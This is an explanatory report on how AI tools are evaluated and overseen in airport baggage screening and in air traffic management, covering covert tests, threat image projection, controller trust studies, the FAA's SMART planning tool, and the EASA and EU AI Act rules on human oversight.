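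A trial with real passengers can easily measure how many images officers no longer view, how many bags they search and how long passengers wait. It can count missed threats only if someone plants them as a test or examines the unflagged images afterwards. A report of shorter queues at Nashville would therefore not be enough to judge the workflow.

### Covert tests

A covert test with a prohibited item in a bag involves the scanner, the screener who views the image and any colleague who opens the bag, so it comes closer than a laboratory test to measuring the whole checkpoint.

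The DHS Inspector General ran covert tests at American checkpoints in 2015 and 2017, before TSA officers had the new software, so the results are only of historical interest for judging it. DHS OIG (2021), a report from the Inspector General's office, still described two-dimensional X-ray machines as the TSA's main system for cabin baggage. It added that in 2016 the TSA had identified a need for equipment that detected more kinds of explosives and raised fewer false alarms.

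The most detailed published results come from one European airport. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1,200 covert tests from 2015 to 2019 in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. Each test used an item hidden in cabin baggage, and screeners found it in 79 percent of tests. None of the X-ray machines had automated explosives detection, so the screeners worked without any of the software that now marks threats.

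Hit rates varied widely with the difficulty rating that the airport's quality control team gave each test, so the overall 79 percent is not the chance of stopping any given prohibited item. For a gun at the baseline checkpoint, the team's statistical model implies a hit rate of about 82 percent at the easiest level, 61 percent at the middle level and 35 percent at the hardest. An airport could therefore raise its overall score by running easier tests. However, the team reviewed each rating after learning the result, so it may have rated some tests as difficult because screeners had failed them.

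Covert tests could show whether prohibited-item detection helps, but a fair comparison would take many of them. If the software raised the hit rate from 79 to 85 percent, testers would need about 640 tests with it and 640 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. That is more than this airport carried out in four years. A few dozen tests at a trial checkpoint could reveal a severe failure or a very large improvement, but not a difference of a few percentage points.

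### What projected threats can add

Threat image projection produces far more data than covert tests. The same airport recorded 1.2 million projected threats in four years, about 820 a day, compared with fewer than one covert test a day. Buser and colleagues examined whether screeners who do well on projected threats also do well on real objects.

Screeners who score better on projected threats also do moderately better in covert tests. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly one and a half times the odds of finding the item in a covert test. If an average screener finds 79 percent of the items, the better one would find about 85 percent. Earlier evidence was less consistent. Buser and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another.

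Screeners scored higher on projected threats than in covert tests, so a screener who finds 90 percent of projected threats will probably find fewer than 90 percent of real ones. Projected threats are more useful for comparing groups of screeners or following a group over time. An individual's score depends a good deal on chance. Buser and colleagues wanted at least 70 percent of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between screeners. That required roughly 100 projected threats per screener while the average hit rate was below 90 percent, and 189 in the last half-year, when scores had risen. When a low score leads to compulsory retraining, they recommend a stricter standard of at least 80 percent. Meeting it in the last half-year required 324 projected threats per screener, and more than four fifths of the screeners had seen fewer.

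The rise in scores made the measure worse because screeners' scores differed less. Prohibited-item detection could add to this problem. If the software draws a frame around most projected guns, nearly everyone will find them, and the scores will no longer show which screeners would miss a gun without a frame. Airports would need to score framed and unframed threats separately.

The software would also have to analyse a projected threat as it would a real one. If the scanner added a projected gun after the software had examined the bag, the software would not frame it, and the test would make the software look useless. Under image on alarm only, a projected threat that the software misses never reaches a screener. It tests only the software, so the airport needs a different test for screeners.

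Projected threats have two further limits as a measure of the whole checkpoint. They give a hit rate but no false alarm rate, because the system does not distinguish false alarms from real bags that screeners reject for legitimate reasons, such as too much liquid. They also test only how screeners judge the image, while a covert test can include the search of the bag. Buser and colleagues therefore advise airports not to replace covert tests with projected threats. They add that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe when the system reports that no threat was inserted.

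### Screening from another room

Screeners usually sit beside the X-ray machine, but an airport can send the images to people working elsewhere. CASRA reports that its researchers found remote screeners detected more prohibited items than screeners at the lane but took longer to examine the images. In both settings, detection fell the longer screeners worked, and it fell more when the task load was high.

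CASRA's summary gives no numbers, so it doesn't show how large the improvement was. Some of the improvement may come from the extra time, since people who look for longer tend to find more. An airport that moved its screeners to another room but pressed them to keep up the old pace might lose part of the benefit. The decline over time suggests that screeners would still need breaks in a quieter room.

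Remote screening could be combined with image on alarm only. Defense Daily's *Tech Developments* describes a DHS demonstration at a small airport in Massachusetts, in which software sent flagged CT images to remote screeners. A single screener could then handle the flagged images from several lanes. If the airport cut staff in proportion to the drop in images, each screener would view as many images as before, but all of them would be flagged. CASRA's result for high task load gives some reason to worry that this might be more tiring than ordinary screening.

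### Faster and steadier screening

One argument for the software is the number of images officers have to review. The TSA's head told Congress in 2024 that officers would review well over 6 million images on the busiest days, according to CDO Magazine's *TSA to use AI to detect prohibited items at US airports*. He also said the agency's own testing had found constant review very fatiguing. Most of the images show harmless bags. Smiths Detection argues that alarm-only viewing would let officers skip routine images and concentrate on the bags that need attention.

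CASRA found that detection declines with time on task, which supports the premise of this argument. Software does not get tired, and a machine that performs equally well at the start and end of a shift would be valuable. But consistency may not always be an advantage, because software may miss the same kind of object every time, at every airport that runs the same version, whereas a tired screener's misses may be scattered across many kinds. A screener who also views the image gives the airport a second chance to find the object.

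Whether less work for screeners improves security also depends on how airports use the time saved. They could let screeners spend longer on difficult images or employ fewer screeners. Lufthansa Group (2023), whose airlines benefit from short queues, argued for the second, writing that automatic detection would allow fewer staff to check more people and could replace missing personnel in the medium term. This is a reasonable answer to a staff shortage, but it would not necessarily make the remaining screeners less tired.

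No airport, authority or manufacturer appears to have published a comparison of screeners working with and without prohibited-item detection software on passengers' bags. Withholding hit rates may be partly justified, because detailed figures could help an attacker, but the case for withholding other results is weaker. An airport could publish the number of harmless bags searched, the time spent on each image or the change in its covert test score without revealing which objects the software misses.

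Screeners who see only flagged images may also lose skill. They would rarely view an ordinary bag, so they might become worse at judging one when the software failed and the airport had to return to viewing every image. They would also have less practice in searching an image with no frame to direct them. There is some support for this concern from the trainee controllers who had trouble showing they could detect conflicts after working with a conflict probe.

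Screeners might, however, detect more of the threats they do see, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and threats are more common among flagged images than among all images. No published study appears to have measured either effect at a checkpoint. An airport could measure them by testing its screeners on a full set of unmarked images before the change and every few months afterwards, and by giving some of them regular practice in the old method.

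Any such effects could eventually matter at many airports. Afar's *TSA's New Security Scanners Could Mean Stricter Carry-On Size Limits* reports that the TSA had installed 1,162 CT scanners at 296 airports by 6 July 2026. Most of these scanners may never run in image-on-alarm-only mode, but they produce the kind of three-dimensional image that software from SeeTrue and Smiths Detection analyses.

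### Synthetic bags for testing

Developers and independent researchers have few images of bags for training and testing detection software. Undated slides from the TSA describe large, high-quality datasets as the bottleneck in developing better algorithms. A DHS programme manager told Passenger Terminal Today that only a limited number of images of specially prepared bags were available, and that developers had to be vetted to see them.

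DHS has responded by paying a company called Cignal to create synthetic baggage images. FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans* reports that the set contains 250 images that resemble scans from the TSA's machines. Equipment manufacturers and other AI developers can request access through the company's website. DHS hopes the images will help developers reduce false alarms and improve accuracy. A 2026 meeting paper published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, notes that synthetic images can also represent situations too rare or dangerous to collect in quantity.

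The dataset is useful mainly because people outside the established manufacturers can get it. It is too small to measure reliably how well software detects each kind of object. If the 250 images contained ten kinds of threat in equal numbers, there would be 25 of each. Software that found 22 of them would have a measured hit rate of 88 percent, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 70 to 96 percent.

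Software may also do better or worse on artificial images than on real ones. An algorithm trained on synthetic bags could learn to recognise flaws in the images instead of the threats, as screeners may do with projected threats. Developers would need to check their results on real scans, which are still hard to obtain.

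## AI in air traffic management: field studies, first deployments and rules

Controllers have worked for years with rule-based software that predicts conflicts. Machine-learned tools are now joining it, either to advise controllers directly or to plan the traffic that reaches them. How controllers treat the older software in daily work gives some idea of what they will need from the new tools.

### Watching controllers at work

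Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two British operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also talked with 12 controllers and with instructors at a national training college. Their method, ethnography, involves watching people in their normal surroundings and asking them to explain what they do.

One controller said that whenever an aircraft needed to climb, a tool listed many possible conflicts, at least half of which "were never conflicts". Another thought that 90 percent of what a tool did was "spot on", but had learned to be careful in certain situations after being caught out. These estimates are impressions rather than measurements. They could both be right even if the controllers meant the same tool, because the first covers only the warnings and the second seems to cover everything the tool does.

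Procter and Rouncefield use the term "trust contours" for this uneven kind of trust. A controller may, for instance, accept a tool's predictions for aircraft in level flight but check them for climbing aircraft. A person whose trust varies in this way has no single level of trust to report in a questionnaire, which may be one reason screeners' trust scores predicted so little about which flags they accepted.

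In a second paper from the same research, *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) explain how controllers find out where a tool is weak. They remember awkward cases, hear about others from colleagues, and use what they know about how the tool works. For example, one conflict detector bases its predictions on the instructions controllers have issued, so a controller who knows this can work out that it may be wrong about an aircraft whose latest instruction is not yet in the system. When in doubt, controllers compare a tool's output with that of other tools. Controllers are also trained never to rely on tools alone.

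Controllers judge each other in much the same way. They work in watches, groups that share a shift pattern and get to know each other's habits. When handing over an aircraft to an experienced colleague whose style is familiar, a controller may leave more unsaid and use shortcuts that save time and fuel, but is more formal with a newly qualified colleague and states every intention. Even a stranger gets some trust, because they have passed the institution's training and test for that sector.

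Procter and Rouncefield call this arrangement a "trust architecture", in which trust in colleagues, trust in the institution and trust in tools each make up for gaps in the others. They argue that anyone who introduces AI should adapt this architecture rather than replace it. For example, if an AI tool takes over the coordination between two controllers, they may lose the conversations in which they learn how far to trust each other, and perhaps the tool.

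### What a simulator cannot show, and what it can

The observations showed that controllers pick up tips about tools from each other over months, and that different watches use the same equipment differently, so a trial with one watch may be a poor guide to how another will use a tool. A few days in a simulator would probably miss both. Controllers in the simulator experiments mostly worked through the researchers' scenarios alone, with little chance to ask a colleague whether a warning mattered.

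An observer in an operations room cannot tell how often controllers wrongly dismiss a warning, because nearly all the traffic stays safely apart whether the controllers judged well or just had plenty of room. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that tools need not be perfect to be useful as long as controllers can recognise when to doubt them. That is plausible, and the safety of everyday air traffic supports it, but they did not measure how well controllers recognise those cases. Researchers can measure this in a simulator by giving the same controllers right and wrong advice and counting how often they accept each.

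Ethnography and simulation experiments would work well together. Ethnographers could ask controllers where a tool tends to fail, and experimenters could put those failures into a simulation, along with some that no controller has mentioned. If controllers caught the familiar failures but missed the others, their knowledge of where the tool fails would be accurate but incomplete.

### Project Bluebird

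Both papers belong to Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. The project is developing AI agents, programs that manage simulated aircraft themselves instead of only giving warnings. The researchers studying trust therefore work on a project meant to make such agents usable, although their papers don't read as promotional.

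*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a method in which AI agents take simulator exercises from the regulated course that trains and examines new controllers, and expert instructors judge their performance. This is a more realistic test than a score invented by researchers, such as the number of conflicts avoided, because an instructor can also object to a solution that is safe but would cause problems for the next controller.

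The test resembles the qualification that lets controllers place basic trust in someone they don't know. However, an examiner who passes a human trainee can assume a lot about how people behave in situations the exam doesn't cover. An AI agent might pass the same exercises and then respond to an unusual request or a damaged aircraft in a way no trainee would. It would need to pass a much wider set of tests than a person before passing justified the same trust.

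A pass would also be weak evidence of how well the agent works with a controller. Procter and Rouncefield describe two likely arrangements. In one, the controller works the sector and accepts or rejects the agent's recommendations. In the other, the agent works the sector and the controller steps in when an action looks wrong. Experiments on resolution advisories are relevant to the first arrangement. In the second, controllers must watch a system that is nearly always right and maintain a skill they seldom use. British controllers must already spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified, and regulators would have to decide whether hours spent supervising an agent count. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles and keeping some hands-on work, which would protect skills but reduce the labour the agent saves.

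### What SMART does

The FAA uses its new planning tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), daily, but the tool does not control aircraft. SMART began limited operation around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026. By 11 November, Scripps News had reported that the FAA was using it nationwide. Air Space Intelligence builds SMART under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, SMART is an addition to a larger system that will replace the FAA's ageing traffic flow software.

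SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty. It forecasts where traffic will become too dense and suggests different routes or departure times. Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, reports that it uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI, the kind that writes text. Some members of Congress worried that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information, but that word mostly refers to invented statements in generated text. A predictive model is less likely to fail in that way, though its forecasts can still be wrong, for example by predicting clear sky where there will be a thunderstorm.

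AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* describes the route that a suggestion takes:

1. FAA specialists in Washington study the system's output and send recommendations to the FAA's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia.
2. The command centre passes recommendations on to individual air traffic control facilities.
3. Managers at each facility decide whether to carry them out.

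Controllers then separate the aircraft that arrive. Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* reports that the FAA planned to use the tool first to reschedule flights cancelled because of bad weather, and later to coordinate schedules and flight paths before departure. At the launch, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said the agency was already making "subtle trajectory changes".

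### How a plan made hours earlier can affect safety

FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that SMART is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls it a "planning layer" and says that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, but comes closer to a safety claim by adding that SMART helps them do so.

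A plan can affect safety by changing how many aircraft a controller has to handle at once, even if none of its instructions would bring two aircraft together. In an invented sector, controllers can comfortably handle 18 aircraft. Planners choose routes that keep the forecast peak below 18, but the actual peak differs from the forecast. The table shows how often the actual peak would exceed 18 if the forecast errors followed a bell curve.

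| Forecast peak | Chance of more than 18 aircraft, typical error of 2 | Chance of more than 18 aircraft, typical error of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 aircraft | about 1% | almost none |
| 16 aircraft | about 11% | under 1% |
| 17 aircraft | about 23% | about 7% |

If SMART halves the typical forecast error and planners keep the peak at 14 aircraft, overloads almost disappear. If they plan for 16, the sector carries more traffic and is still slightly safer than before. But if they plan for 17, overloads become about five times as common as they were with the old forecast, even though the new one is more accurate. The fact sheet's list of benefits includes making full use of existing capacity and creating room for new airlines, cargo operators and air taxis, so the FAA evidently plans to use some of the improvement for extra traffic. The amount of traffic it adds will probably affect safety more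 than whether the software is AI.

The number of aircraft is also only a rough measure of a sector's difficulty. Controllers qualify for particular sectors because each has its own traffic patterns, and a reroute that sends aircraft across the normal flow may add more work than the same number of aircraft on the usual routes. A reroute can also relieve one sector by adding traffic to its neighbour.

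A single nationwide system may also spread mistakes. The FAA wants airlines and its own staff to plan from the same information, which should stop them from working against each other. But when they used separate forecasts, a disagreement could alert someone to an error. If the shared forecast is wrong about a line of storms, planners in several centres may send aircraft towards the same gap.

An accident is still unlikely, because traffic managers can restrict the flow when a sector fills up, and controllers can slow aircraft down or hold them. For a poor plan to cause an accident, all of these safeguards would have to fail, and a controller would then have to lose track of a conflict. But overload makes such lapses more likely, and the controller in the 2025 Washington collision was handling a dozen aircraft at the time.

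SMART could also reduce the danger, because it includes controller staffing in its calculations and the FAA is short of controllers. According to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*, which cites the Washington Post, there were about 11,000 certified controllers in April against a target of 12,563. A planner who can see a day ahead that a facility will be short of staff can send it less traffic.

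### The dispute over the launch

Officials and the vendor answer most objections by saying that people make the decisions. "The machine never makes a decision," said Phillip Buckendorf, head of Air Space Intelligence, in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*. He described SMART as a tool that works out the consequences of traffic managers' choices several moves ahead, as in chess. He said it is similar to software his company has supplied to airline dispatchers. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy later called it essentially "dumb AI".

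On the day of the launch, Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, demanded that the FAA suspend the tool until controllers had given feedback and stress tests had been independently verified. He said he had learned that controllers had neither helped to design SMART nor received training on it. Duffy dismissed the complaint as "complete stupidity", arguing that the software predicts weather and so helps people make better decisions. His argument gives a reason to expect a benefit but no evidence that the predictions are good.

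*Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported on 2 October that "a good conversation" with Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries. But a week later he joined more than two dozen other lawmakers in asking for a pause. In a statement quoted in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, he again asked for controllers' feedback and independently verified testing, and wanted the FAA to make the findings public. He seems less alarmed about what SMART does but still wants proof that it works.

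The controllers' union, NATCA, neither supported nor condemned SMART. In a statement quoted in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, it said that it had "not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not comment on its effect on controllers. The FAA therefore launched the tool without help from the organisation best placed to collect controllers' experience of sudden changes in traffic, although this does not show that SMART is unsafe. The British studies suggest that controllers learn a tool's weak points partly from each other, and controllers who hear about a tool only a few days before it arrives have no time to do that.

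### An evaluation that nobody has published

In their letter of 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), the lawmakers wrote that they understood there would be a 90-day evaluation before SMART went nationwide. They asked what data the FAA would collect, who would evaluate the system and what would count as success. A 90-day evaluation starting at launch would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA announced the expansion to all 22 en route centres on 10 November, day 50.

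According to Davis, officials say phased testing, staff training and assessments came before the expansion. The officials may well have seen enough by then to be confident, but neither the FAA nor any outside body appears to have published an evaluation. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that two dozen House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had "yet to receive any substantive information" showing proper validation. They gave the FAA until 30 November to answer. According to MeriTalk, Rick Larsen, who led the group, had also led an October request for GAO to examine the FAA's risk assessments and performance measures for SMART.

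The FAA says that SMART helped to reroute 180 flights between its launch and 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying time altogether. The FAA's example of a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes is evidently unusual. These figures suggest that the tool can find shorter routes, but they do not show how many recommendations facilities rejected, whether other flights lost time, or what happened to the busiest sectors. The savings are also estimates, because the rerouted flights did not fly their original routes.

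An earlier figure is even harder to interpret because Bedford did not explain what it measured. In CAPA's *We've got a real opportunity to do something transformational with AI* (2026), he said that three competing vendors had all built digital copies of the airspace that matched reality "at about a 96% confidence level". The figure might be, for example, the share of flights whose position the model predicted within some distance. Even a model that closely matches ordinary days could do badly in severe weather, when planners most need help.

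Critics have also linked SMART to a telecommunications failure that, three days after the expansion, stopped flights across the country for nearly five hours. The November letter mentions the failure, but SMART does not seem to have caused it. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. That explanation is credible for a telecommunications failure, but it would not rule out SMART as a contributor to an overloaded sector, because a recommendation can change the traffic once a person has approved it.

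US rules could determine what evidence the FAA must provide. According to the October letter, a White House memorandum on federal use of AI classes AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, complete an impact assessment with independent review, and train operators. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA had put SMART in this class. If managers follow SMART's recommendations most of the time, it has a large influence on where aircraft go, even though the FAA could argue that a planning tool doesn't control anything. It would then be odd to exempt SMART because managers review its recommendations, since nobody has yet shown that this review is effective.

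### Europe's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how the person and the machine share authority. Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, distinguishes three levels, each with two parts. The air traffic examples in the table are not EASA's own.

| Level | What the system does | The person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
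| 1A | Collects or analyses information | Full | Software forecasts the traffic in a sector |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | Software proposes a reroute to a manager |
| 2A | Carries out what a person has directed | Full | A controller chooses a turn and the software sends it to the aircraft |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | An agent works a sector while a controller watches |
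| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts a person when necessary | Limited | An agent works several sectors and calls a controller if it detects a problem |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | An agent works a sector with nobody watching |

SMART would fit at Level 1B of EASA's scale, although EASA has no authority over American airspace. An agent that only recommends actions to a controller would also be at Level 1B, while one that works the sector itself under a controller's supervision would be at Level 2B. The scale is useful for separating these two kinds of agent, which people often group together as "AI with a human in the loop".

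EASA's classification is less useful for distinguishing between tools at the same level, because the level alone does not show how much authority a person can use in practice. A traffic manager with three hours to consider a reroute and a controller with 20 seconds to consider a turn both formally have full authority, but the controller may be able to do little more than accept or ignore the advice. EASA's guidance addresses some of this elsewhere, in separate objectives for explaining outputs to users and for human factors.

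EASA is turning the guidance in the concept paper into rules. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, with general specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2, and planned a second to apply them to particular fields of aviation. The first proposal does not cover Level 3, which would include an agent that works without supervision and calls for help when it needs it.

### The EU AI Act takes an indirect route

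Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output.

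Airports and control centres do not have to follow Article 14 directly, because the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to AI covered by the laws on civil aviation security and aviation safety. Instead, the Act amends those laws. When the European Commission writes detailed rules for AI in aviation, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, "into account".

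For baggage screening, this duty applies to rules on the approval and use of security equipment. The rules that let prohibited-item software decide which images a screener sees date from 2023, before the Act, so the duty will affect them only when the Commission revises them or adds to them. For air traffic management, it applies to AI that is a safety component. Under the Act, a safety component is one that has a safety function or whose failure would endanger people. A European counterpart of SMART would not be exempt merely because its purpose is to reduce delays. The legal question would be whether a bad forecast endangers anyone when controllers still direct the aircraft.

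"Into account" is also weaker than "comply with", so the Commission can adapt the requirements to aviation, which has long experience of certifying safety equipment. This may be sensible, but readers can't tell from Article 14 alone what a screener or a controller will get from it.

Even a faithful version of the article might not achieve much. Awareness of a bias does not remove it, and in the experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, students who read an explanation of the machine's likely errors detected no more weapons than the others. The article also mentions only the mistake of relying too much on the machine, not that of relying on it too little. The screeners in the Swiss experiments often dismissed correct flags for explosives, and a warning against over-reliance could make them dismiss more. Under image on alarm only, screeners don't see unflagged bags, so being aware of the bias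 cannot help them there.

### When "the human decides" is a safeguard

European lawmakers, the FAA and the vendor all rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. To do so, that person needs enough time, some information from other sources, and a real ability to reject the AI's advice.

SMART's recommendations concern traffic that is hours or days away, so a specialist usually has time to consult a colleague or wait for a new weather forecast. At four flights a day, several people can study each reroute, but if SMART produced hundreds a day, each would get far less attention unless the FAA added staff.

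It is less clear whether managers have the information they need to judge SMART's advice. They know their own facility's sectors well and may notice that a reroute crosses a busy arrival stream, but they may not be able to tell why SMART recommended that route or how uncertain its forecast was. British controllers can compare their conflict detector with radar and other tools, whereas a manager who checks SMART against a display of its own output is not checking it independently.

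Facilities can, in principle, reject a recommendation. The lawmakers asked in October whether controllers can still override one after their managers have accepted it, and whether the FAA records such decisions. The FAA does not appear to have answered in public. Pressure may matter as much as the formal rule. Managers may have to explain a visible delay if they reject a reroute, but they seldom have to explain a sector that was a little too busy because they accepted one. The lawmakers' November letter also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the speed of the rollout. These reports are unproven, but staff who believed them would have a reason to keep quiet about a bad recommendation.

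Having several reviewers helps only if each one checks. Suppose three reviewers, working independently, would each catch half of the unsound recommendations. Together they would let through one in eight. If the second and third assumed that the first had checked, half would get through, although the FAA could still accurately say that three people had approved each one.

A log of accepted and rejected recommendations would help, but very few rejections could mean either that the tool is excellent or that the reviewers are careless. The FAA could instead test its reviewers much as airports test screeners, by occasionally inserting a recommendation that a careful person should reject and withdrawing it before it affects any flight. If reviewers caught 60 out of 60 such recommendations, the FAA could be fairly confident that they miss fewer than about 5 percent of errors of that kind.
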